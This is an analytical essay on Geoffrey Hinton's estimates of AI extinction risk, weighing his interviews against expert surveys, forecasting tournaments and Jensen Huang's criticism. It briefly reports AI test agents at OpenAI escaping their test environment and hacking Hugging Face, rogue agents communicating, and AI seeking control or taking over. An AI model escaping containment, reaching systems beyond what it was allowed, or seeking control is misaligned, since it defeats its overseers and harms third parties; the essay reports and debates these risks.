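In October he talked more about how long people had to prepare. On the 6 October episode of the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*, host Nayeema Raza asked him whether AI would really kill all humans. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese write-up of the episode, describes his answer as not simply pessimistic. He thought AI development would not stop and that people should not refuse to use it, because it was too valuable in science, medicine and education. He wanted companies to prove that their most powerful models were safe before releasing them, as drug makers must, and thought there might be only one or two years left to set up such a system.

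He told the Guardian much the same in an interview published on 13 October, saying that people were creating "alien beings" and that "we only have a couple of years to adapt to that". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton also replied there to criticism from Jensen Huang, saying he was not predicting anything specific and comparing the danger to a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. The couple of years is a deadline for action, not a forecast that the catastrophe will happen by 2028.

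On 20 October Hinton appeared at Starmus, a science festival, in Arona, Tenerife. The next day El País published an interview with him, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026). Its headline quotes him as saying, "I'm not a doomer. I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". The number is more surprising because the opening paragraphs describe him as a man who partly regrets his life's work and has become a "prophet of catastrophe".

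The Spanish edition also gives 1 percent, according to a radio station's repost of El País' *Geoffrey Hinton, el padrino de la IA* (2026). It is therefore unlikely that somebody dropped a zero in translation, but a mistake could have happened earlier, for instance in the reporter's notes or when an editor cut the quotation to fit a headline. No correction has surfaced.

Other reports from the same month seem to contradict the headline, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. When Constantin writes on 16 October that Hinton "has put" the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 percent, she is giving his established figure as background. The 10 percent in the bus comparison refers to the imaginary bus. Hinton's last known direct comment on a number for extinction was on Newsnight, six weeks before the El País piece, when he reportedly called 1 percent silly.

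He could have changed his mind, but going from 10 percent to 1 percent would have been a large change, from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 1 to 99. To justify it, he would need to have learned something in those six weeks that was 11 times as likely if AI is safe as if it is going to kill everyone. Nothing he said that autumn sounds like such a discovery. In November, Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News asked him whether AI could really rise up and exterminate mankind, and he replied, "I think there is a significant chance of that" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He added that people could still do a lot to prevent it but were not putting in nearly enough effort.

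The word "significant" could still describe a 1 percent risk, since a 1 percent chance of everyone dying is significant by any ordinary standard of safety. But if Hinton had just cut his estimate by nine tenths, one might have expected him to mention it.

Alternatively, the headline may have shortened what he said. He had used 1 percent as a lower bound in the CBS interview, and a headline writer could have cut "more than 1 percent" or "even if it's only 1 percent" to "1 percent". The sentence "I'm not a doomer" is weak evidence against this, because it fits a low estimate better than a lower bound.

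He might also have meant 1 percent a year. This would fit his other figures well, since a steady risk of 1 percent a year comes to 9.6 percent over ten years and 18 percent over twenty. But there is no evidence that he said "a year", and people seldom state extinction risk as an annual rate.

The conflict therefore remains unresolved. El País is a serious newspaper that interviewed Hinton and put the words in quotation marks in two languages, so its headline can't be dismissed just because it is inconvenient. But the headline alone is not enough to show that he has revised his estimate, because it includes neither the question he was asked nor the period he was talking about, and he spoke as gravely as ever a few weeks later. Anyone who quotes the 1 percent figure should also mention what he said on Newsnight.

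The table lists what he said after the Today interview, leaving out the podcast.

| Date | Interview or event | Number | Outcome | Time horizon | How he described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | CBS | 10–20% | AI becoming much smarter than people and taking control | None | "Just a wild guess" |
| June 2025 | Steven Bartlett | 10–20% | AI wiping people out | None | Gut feeling |
| July 2025 | Nicholas Thompson | 20%, suggested by Thompson | "Something catastrophic", then AI devouring everyone | 20 years | "More or less, yes"; "just gut feelings" |
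| August 2025 | Ai4 conference | 10–20% | AI wiping out humanity | None | An estimate, in the report's words |
| 9 September 2026 | BBC Newsnight | 10%, in reply to "more than 10%" | AI killing all humans | 10 years, in the question | "Not an unreasonable estimate" |
| 13 October 2026 | The Guardian | 10%, for a bus crash | A comparison with the risk from AI | "A couple of years" to adapt | Not predicting anything specific |
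| 21 October 2026 | El País | 1%, in the headline | AI destroying "us" | None in the headline | "I'm not a doomer" |
| November 2026 | Channel 4 News | None | AI exterminating mankind | None | "A significant chance" |

### The same number over a shorter period

Leaving the 1 percent aside, Hinton's figure has hardly moved since 2024, while the period attached to it has fallen from 30 years, in newspaper reports of the Today interview, to ten. A fixed probability over a shorter period means a greater danger in each year. If the risk is the same every year, and h is the chance of extinction in any one year given that people have survived until then, the total risk over T years is

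P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

The term (1 − h)^T is the chance of surviving T years in a row. Solving for the yearly risk gives

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

For the two ends of Hinton's range, the yearly risk comes out as follows.

| Time horizon | Yearly risk if the total is 10% | Yearly risk if the total is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.35% | 0.74% |
| 20 years | 0.53% | 1.1% |
| 10 years | 1.05% | 2.2% |

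Shortening the horizon from 30 years to ten therefore triples the yearly risk. On Newsnight he accepted only the 10 percent, which over ten years is 1.05 percent a year. That is higher than the yearly risk for 20 percent over 30 years, the top of his range. By this measure he had become more worried, though someone who saw "10%" in 2026 after "10% to 20%" in 2024 might think he had become slightly less so.

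If Hinton's view of the yearly danger had not changed since December 2024, his estimate for ten years instead of 30 should have been 3.5 to 7.2 percent. If 10 to 20 percent is right for the next ten years and the danger then continues at the same rate, the risk over 30 years is 27 to 49 percent. The upper end is nearly as high as the "more than 50%" he gave METR as his own view.

A constant yearly risk is a convenient assumption, but it does not describe the danger Hinton has in mind. He is worried about what happens when AI becomes more capable than people. On that view there is little risk of extinction beforehand and a great deal around the time it happens, so the total depends mostly on two numbers:

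P(extinction by year T) ≈ P(superintelligence by year T) × P(extinction | superintelligence)

This assumes that extinction, if it comes, comes soon after superintelligence. Suppose that in 2024 Hinton thought superintelligence had an 80 percent chance of arriving within 30 years and, if it arrived, a one in eight chance of causing extinction, for a total risk of 10 percent. If he now gives it the same 80 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and has changed his mind about nothing else, the total is still 10 percent, and that figure would have accurately described his view both times. This is the best defence of a stable number, and it fits the possibility that the periods he listed on Newsnight were forecasts of when AI will overtake people.

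### A stable belief or a familiar phrase

The defence works only if the chance of disaster once superintelligence exists has stayed the same, and Hinton's statements suggest that it should have risen. He thinks survival depends on working out how to live with such systems before they arrive, and there is less time to do that if they are coming in ten years instead of 30. He told Thompson in 2025 that things were probably getting worse, and Kennedy in 2026 that the effort was nowhere near enough.

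Hinton's public figure should also have risen if the people around him have become more worried, because he told METR that he lowers it to allow for other people's doubts. By 2026, researchers inside the leading companies were publicly putting the risk at 10 percent or more within a decade, and Alpañés writes that many people had followed Hinton's lead since 2023.

Hinton came away from a private briefing for US senators slightly more optimistic, 虎嗅网 reports, though he pointed out that the senators who attended were the ones already concerned about AI. On Newsnight he argued that countries would end up cooperating to stop AI from replacing people, because they all want to prevent it. His only doubt was whether they would act in time. These are modest reasons for hope, and they are unlikely to have exactly offset everything else.

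A simpler explanation is that the range is too wide to reflect such changes. Somebody whose estimate rose from 11 to 19 percent could still truthfully say "10 to 20". Repetition would help keep the figure in place, and so would anchoring, since interviewers now often mention a figure themselves. Hinton has given the same range for a takeover and for extinction, sometimes within 20 years and sometimes with no stated period, and a considered estimate would normally change when the question does.

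Hinton rejected a figure of 1 percent on Newsnight, if the report is accurate, and he has never moved toward Yudkowsky's near certainty. His interviews fit a steady belief that the danger is much too large to ignore and that disaster is still avoidable, and "10 to 20 percent" has become his usual way of putting it. If that reading is right, his repetition of the number is fair evidence of his general view, but the difference between 10 and 20, or between one year's figure and the next, means very little.

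In the interviews described here, interviewers asked Hinton about at most one event and one period at a time. They could learn more by asking him for the chance of extinction within ten years and then, right after, within 30. The second answer must be at least as high as the first, and it should be higher if he thinks the danger lasts beyond 2036. Asking about the chance of a takeover over the same two periods would show whether he thinks people could survive one.

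## How the figure compares with surveys and forecasting tournaments

In a structured elicitation, survey researchers put the same question to many people under a fixed procedure and publish the spread of answers. The question defines the event and usually gives a deadline. Hinton's interviewers seldom asked him to be that precise, which can leave readers to infer both from a headline.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP that regularly answers new questions about AI and gives written reasons for its answers. Its members are AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are chosen for their unusually accurate record on short-range questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these reasons in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They also found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement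 between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Hinton's "10 to 20 percent" mixes the two in unknown proportions.

Forecasts collected by a fixed procedure can still be misreported. LEAP's organisers asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The average expert said 23 percent, which the institute's report at first described as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after a reader objected, according to *Introducing LEAP*.

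### Estimates from 2026

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Panellists answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' medians but not their means.

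| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Extinction would count as such a catastrophe unless it happened very gradually, so the median expert's probability of extinction by 2100 should be at most about 10 percent, even if progress is rapid. That is the bottom of the range Hinton gave in August 2025 for AI wiping out humanity, and his range did not assume rapid progress. An expert who agreed with both medians and thought the scenarios equally likely would give even the lesser catastrophe a 6 percent chance.

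His Newsnight answer is further from the panel's forecast. He accepted a 10 percent chance that everyone would die by about 2036, while the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050 if progress is rapid. The forecast can't be compared in this way with the AI takeover he described to CBS in 2025, because a takeover might kill few people or none.

A figure of 10 percent also appears in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants could revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. The experts saw at least a 10 percent chance that, on current trends, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk would each cause catastrophic harm within five years. But the study's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. A million people is about one in 8,000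 of the world's population, so this result is not evidence for Hinton's estimate of extinction risk.

### What AI researchers said

The best-known survey on AI extinction risk comes from AI Impacts, a research group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers in the autumn of 2023, and 15 percent took part. It randomly gave each participant one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

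| Question | Number answering | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The middle row should not be the highest, because losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction and can't be more probable than all of them together. Yet the median doubled when the question named loss of control, as it also had in the 2022 survey. People probably find a disaster more believable once someone has told them how it would happen.

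The researchers also asked nearly everyone to assume that AI would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent among possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5 percent, but the mean was lower, at 9 percent. One would expect a higher mean, since the question assumed powerful AI and covered disasters other than extinction. Respondents who would otherwise have given high answers may have lowered them to leave room for good outcomes.

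The middle half of the answers to the question in the top row spans 19 percentage points. Since the median is 5 percent, the lower end must lie between 0 and 5 percent, and the upper end between 19 and 24. Roughly a quarter of the AI researchers surveyed therefore gave Hinton's 20 percent or more. His 10 percent is less unusual, because between 41 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave 10 percent or more. His private "more than 50%" is far above what most of them said.

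The event is broader than extinction, though, because "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" could include a takeover that left people alive. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but some evidence suggests the fraction is low. Newspapers dropped the distinction, and according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were all variations on researchers seeing a 5 percent chance that AI "could wipe out humanity". Hinton also uses one range for both takeover and extinction, which makes his figure easier to compare with the survey's, but only because neither figure separates the two outcomes.

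### Why the mean is three times the median

All three means in the table fall within Hinton's range, but two of the medians are 5 percent or less. For example, suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 78 percent. Their median is 5 percent and their mean is 16.2 percent, the same as in the real survey. Four of the ten answer 10 percent or more, which is also close to the proportion in the survey.

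The two most worried people contribute 118 of the 162 points. If the most worried person had said 28 percent instead of 78, the mean would have dropped from 16.2 to 11.2 and the median would still be 5. No answer can be below zero, so none can be as far below the median as the highest answers are above it. Statisticians call such a distribution right-skewed, and its mean is usually above its median.

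The median is the better guide to what a typical AI researcher thinks. The mean is one way of pooling opinions, giving every respondent's probability equal weight. If the people Hinton knows resemble the survey's respondents, and he was doing something like averaging when he allowed for "the opinions of everybody I know", he would have arrived at around 16 percent. His range fairly describes the field's average, which is a point in his favour. But a journalist would be wrong to write that most AI researchers agree with him, because the mean doesn't show what most of them think.

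### The tournament of 2022

A survey respondent may spend a few seconds on the question about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted people to argue about it first, so from June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other.

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the risk of human extinction by 2100 from all causes at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent and 0.38 percent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. If Hinton's range refers to this century, its low end of 10 percent is more than three times the experts' median for AI and about 26 times the superforecasters'. The gap is larger if his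 range refers to the next ten or twenty years.

Hinton's estimate is still within the range of opinion, however. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a post about a later survey, calculated from the tournament's data that the middle 90 percent of estimates ran from roughly one in a million to 37 percent, excluding seven people who said exactly zero. Because the estimates varied so widely, the medians are a poor summary of what the group thought.

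Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not narrow the gap between experts and superforecasters. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. Half of the experts who started dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical of their field.

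The institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned participants, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion. That excludes an AI takeover under which a large population lived on in comfort. The top of Hinton's range therefore matches the estimate of people selected for their concern, on a question close to extinction, and is more than 160 times the sceptics' figure.

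### Whether surveys deserve more trust

The choice of respondents can change the result more than any change of wording. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of people who work on such risks, asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who allowed publication gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent, and none answered below 5 percent. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent would have been below the median, although the question didn't specify AI as the cause. His "more than 50%" would have put him in about the most pessimistic quarter of these respondents.

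An audience at a public event at Harvard was even more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before the event began, on a question adapted from the one in the top row of the AI Impacts table. The organisers added the word "unimpeded", offered bands of probability to choose from, and asked the question more than two years later. People who go to an event about existential risk are also likely to be worried about it already. Hinton's estimate can look high or low depending on which of these groups a writer compares it with.

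AI Impacts tried to avoid overrepresenting researchers worried about AI by writing to every researcher it could reach, offering payment, and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) still thought unconcerned researchers were less likely to have opened the survey. Grace replies in the FAQ that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5 percent. This is good evidence that the median did not come from campaigners.

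It is weaker evidence about the mean, which a small worried group can raise. At most about a tenth of respondents had a particular interest in the subject. If that tenth gave 50 percent on average, the other nine tenths would have averaged about 12 percent, which is still within Hinton's range but near the bottom.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that those least familiar with them are the least concerned. Learning about these ideas may make people more concerned, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to learn about them. A better-informed field would move toward Hinton's estimate only if the first explanation is right.

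Small probabilities cause a different problem, because someone who normally thinks in whole percentages has no convenient way to express one in a million. In a 2023 experiment described by Grace and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when researchers asked for an answer in the form "1 in X" and showed them examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

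Grace doubts that this undermines her survey. She argues that a person who meant a tiny number would type 0 or 1, not 5, and that the many answers of 10 or 50 are unlikely to be attempts at a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher figures. This is a reasonable defence of the median, and it also applies to Hinton, who has thought about the question for years and reportedly called 1 percent silly.

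Close agreement is not a sign of accuracy either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10 percent, and nine tenths of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably repeats Hinton's figure and the survey's results many times, so their answers are far from independent.

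Surveys have one clear advantage over Hinton's interviews, because readers can see their faults. The organisers published the wording and the answers, so anyone can see that the control question gave an inconsistent result. But a survey's estimate of extinction risk can't be scored any more than Hinton's can, and asking a thousand people doesn't help if they all lack the same information.

### The record on AI progress

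In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts of AI progress with what had happened. He found that the public and superforecasters, who have the best general forecasting record, had underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had taken part in the LEAP panel, also scored his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September.

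The experts were also far off. Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and the median date in a December 2024 survey was about 2054. By October 2026 AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems, according to Todd. Experts again came closer than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, where they gave an average probability of 24.6 percent to AI advances that did happen, compared with 9.7 percent from superforecasters, according to Longterm Wiki.

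Superforecasters are trusted because of their record, but their record on AI is poor, which weakens the case for preferring their 0.38 percent to Hinton's range. Their figure is also old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by mid-2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability in 2028, two years earlier than the date the median expert gave.

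But a forecaster can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about the risk of extinction. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38 percent by giving superintelligence a 20 percent chance of arriving this century, and extinction a 1.9 percent chance if it did. If she learned that superintelligence was certain to arrive, her estimate would rise only to 1.9 percent. To reach even 10 percent, she would also have to change her mind about what such a system would do and whether people could stop it, and test scores are not direct evidence about either.

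Todd's results show that most forecasters badly underestimated what AI would be able to do by now, but correctly expected it to have no large effect on economic output or employment.

Even so, mistakes about the speed of AI progress affect the overall estimate. The LEAP experts' median chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Anyone who gave the slow scenario too much weight should now raise their estimate, by up to a factor of five. Nobody has been able to check how dangerous the rapid scenario is.

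## The dispute over whether the figure is scientific

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks Hinton should stop giving his figure. In September 2026 he told two interviewers that forecasts of an AI catastrophe have no basis in science, and the second asked him directly about Hinton. Hinton replied in October, but the two men hardly disagree about where the number comes from. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) notes that Hinton had told CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", because there isn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities.

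### What Huang said

In the first interview, which CBS aired on 20 September, Huang said there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang accepted concerns about AI safety as legitimate but called the public warnings irresponsible. He couldn't understand why AI companies would frighten people about their own products, and concluded that they had "ulterior reasons". He suspected that they wanted relief from laws that already apply to them.

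The New York Times published the second interview, with its podcast host Ezra Klein, three days later. When Klein asked about Hinton's estimate, Huang said the 10 percent was "not grounded on science". He added, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He called such predictions hurtful. He also criticized Hinton's record, saying "All of his predictions have been wrong," in a passage Constantin quoted.

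Klein seems to have asked about yet another event. Scribner describes the question as being about a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes societal collapse, while Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, gives a 10 percent chance of "societal destruction". Hinton's own figures were for extinction or an AI takeover. A society can collapse while most people survive, so anyone who puts extinction at 10 percent should put collapse higher.

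To illustrate the harm, Huang said he feared that young people who keep hearing that AI will take their jobs will see no point in going to university. That worry is reasonable, and the radiologist Tonie Reincke shares it. She told Fortune that talk of AI replacing radiologists may put medical students off the profession and worsen a shortage. But both were describing the effect of job forecasts. Warnings of extinction might also make people despair, though Huang gave no evidence on that.

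Huang also proposed treating the danger as an ordinary engineering problem. Klein raised a recent incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Huang identified two faults: the testers had not isolated the agents properly, and nobody had specified which ways of reaching the objective were off limits. He said that a company shouldn't ship a product that isn't ready, and that if labs cannot contain their experiments at all, "we have to shut the labs down". He supported outside safety auditors. He said Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its effort into verification, whereas most AI labs put 80 percent into making their systems more capable.

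Hinton and Huang both want far more checking than happens now, and Hinton has asked for about a third of AI companies' computing power to go to safety research. They disagree about whether companies will do this on their own. Hinton thinks only governments can make them act. More than 1,300 lab employees had argued in a signed letter that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone, but Huang rejected this and said nobody forces a lab to release an untested product.

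### Interests on both sides

Nvidia supplies the chips for much of the AI industry and, Hong writes, has become the most valuable company in the world as demand for AI has grown. A slowdown would reduce its sales. Huang also has influence over whether one happens. *Understanding Jensen Huang's AI optimism and how it influences President Trump* (Donevan, Ermyas and Summers, 2026) describes him as someone the president listens to. His safety proposal would also benefit Nvidia. He told Klein that the computing used to evaluate AI could grow tenfold, and much of it would presumably run on Nvidia's chips.

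Hinton is now a campaigner as well as a scientist, and a campaigner has reason to prefer a number that gets attention. He spoke at Sanders's briefing for senators on 16 September, a week before the podcast appeared. On 13 October he and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in an open letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. He told the Guardian that day that companies should not be left to regulate themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Geoffrey Hinton Says Trump Knows 'Almost Nothing' About AI* (2026).

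None of this shows that either man is wrong. A listener can check an argument without knowing who pays the person making it. Motives matter more when a speaker offers only his word, and neither Hinton's 10 percent nor Huang's zero comes with a derivation to check. Listeners therefore have some reason to discount both numbers, and less reason to discount what each man says about how AI systems behave.

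### The radiology forecast

Huang's example of a failed prediction was one Hinton made in 2016 at the Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference in Toronto. According to the data science podcast Data Skeptic, Hinton compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote who is already over the edge of the cliff. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years, then added that "it might be ten years". The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that Bengio was also on stage and that nobody there objected.

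Critics often overstate the forecast. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* says Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years, and the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026), in *Fool's Expertise*, says he predicted that radiology would cease to exist by 2021. In the recording, Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists, giving five years as his main estimate and ten as a possibility. The critics' reading is partly justified, though, because his advice makes sense only if radiologists were about to become unnecessary.

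The advice was bad. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. A radiology residency in the US takes five or six years, so hospitals that had followed Hinton's advice in 2016 would have started running short of new specialists at about the time he expected them to be unnecessary.

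One popular illustration of the shortage appears in the headline of *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, a Fortune commentary by Jones (2026). The headline sets Hinton's advice beside a shortfall of 600 "imaging techs" in the San Francisco Bay Area. Those technologists operate the scanners, but Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the scans.

His forecast about AI's ability was more accurate. In 2017, an AI model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But most such models detect only one condition in one kind of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Their accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points at hospitals that didn't supply their training data. By 2025 American regulators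 had cleared more than 700 radiology models, yet only 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all, according to Slashdot's summary of Mousa's article.

General-purpose models were still well behind radiologists in September 2025. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five of them on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists got 83 percent right, trainees 45 percent, and the best model, GPT-5, 30 percent. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the gap in late 2026 may be quite different. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, which quotes him, argues that AI is not ready to do so at scale.

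The five-year forecast was therefore wrong, except on narrow tasks. When the ten-year period ended in November 2026, radiologists still disagreed about whether AI reads scans as well as they do.

Hinton has conceded part of this. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected a "combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to do most image reading. Two months later he told Nicholas Thompson that his timeline was off by a factor of about three, which would move the date to around 2031. The admission is more limited than it sounds, because it is hard to see what could prove a forecaster wrong if he can keep the direction and move the date.

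### What one failed forecast shows about another

Gans separates the prediction in Hinton's radiology forecast, that AI would take over the diagnostic task, from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise. The mistake was in the advice, which also depended on law, insurance and radiologists' daily work, subjects he had no special knowledge of. Radiologists spend only about 36 percent of their time interpreting images. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Faster and cheaper imaging also led doctors to order more scans, and radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025.

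Cantrill thinks Hinton is making the same mistake about extinction, with claims that go far beyond his field. The criticism has some merit. Hinton's argument for a high risk also moves from what machines will be able to do, on which he is an authority, to what will happen to the world, which is outside his expertise. In 2016 he left out the many ways in which people and institutions adjust, and he may be doing so again.

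But what protected radiologists would not obviously protect anyone from the danger Hinton describes now. Hospitals kept their radiologists because regulators, insurers and managers could each decline to let software do the job. Hinton fears a system that doesn't need their permission. Herpfer finds the radiologists' experience reassuring for most jobs, but makes an exception for "this extreme scenario" in which AI becomes generally as capable as people, and Hinton's estimate is about that scenario. Gans similarly compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine, whose survival is a good sign for other workers. Radiologists' full schedules in 2026 are a good sign about employment, but very little evidence about what superintelligence would do.

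Hinton was also much more confident in 2016. He called the radiology forecast "completely obvious", whereas he calls the extinction figure a guess. The failure of a forecast he was sure of is a weaker reason to dismiss one he offers tentatively. His mistakes have also gone in both directions. He expected AI to master radiology too soon, but he expected AI smarter than people to take 30 to 50 years or more, and in 2023 he decided that this was much too slow. That record justifies a wide margin of error around 10 percent, which includes higher numbers as well as lower ones.

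Distrusting Hinton also doesn't justify adopting Huang's position. Suppose a listener puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent before hearing from either man, and a warning from Hinton would normally double her odds, raising her estimate to about 3.9 percent. If the radiology forecast persuades her that he is only 1.2 times as likely to raise the alarm when the danger is real as when it isn't, her estimate rises to 2.4 percent. If she ignores him completely, it stays at 2 percent. To go lower, she would have to believe that Hinton is more likely to raise the alarm when there is no danger than when there is, and one bad forecast about radiologists is far from enough to show that.

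Huang's claim that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong is false. Hinton maintained for decades that neural networks would work, when most of his field had given up on them. Constantin also quotes Hinton's remark to the Guardian about rogue AI agents that communicate with one another, an idea people had dismissed as science fiction only a few years earlier. "And it's all happened," Hinton said. He chose that example himself, just as Huang chose radiology, and nobody appears to have scored all of Hinton's forecasts. In *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, a participant in an online forum asked for examples and could name only the prediction about radiologists. People remember that prediction because it was so confident and so wrong, which makes it a poor sample of his judgement.

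### Hinton's reply and the bus

Hinton answered in the Guardian on 13 October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. If you were told a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus".

The first part of the reply is partly right. A 10 percent chance means that something probably won't happen, so human survival to 2036 would not prove the estimate wrong. Huang was therefore mistaken to treat it like the radiology forecast, whose deadline passed without it coming true. But a probability attached to an event and a period is a forecast, and Hinton had accepted such a probability on Newsnight only a month earlier. If the number only means that the risk is "serious", politicians who quote it as an estimate are misusing it, and he has seldom told them so.

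The bus argument is short because it leaves most of its steps unstated. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody would board a bus after learning that it had a 10 percent chance of crashing.
2. Advanced AI has a comparable chance of ending in disaster.
3. The disaster would be at least as bad as a bus crash.
4. Continuing to develop AI as companies do now is like boarding the bus.
5. No difference between the two cases gives people a good enough reason to board anyway.
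6. So people should not continue as they are.

Nearly everyone would accept the first premise, and the third is obvious if the disaster is extinction. The others need more defence.

Huang objects to premise 2. People know how often buses crash because crashes have been counted, and they would believe a figure of 10 percent only from someone who had, say, inspected the brakes. No comparable records exist for superintelligence. Still, a passenger warned by an experienced mechanic would ask what he had seen, and would not demand statistics before stepping back. In Hinton's case, the equivalent of worn brakes is his argument that AI systems will seek control because control helps with almost any goal, and his warning is only as strong as that argument.

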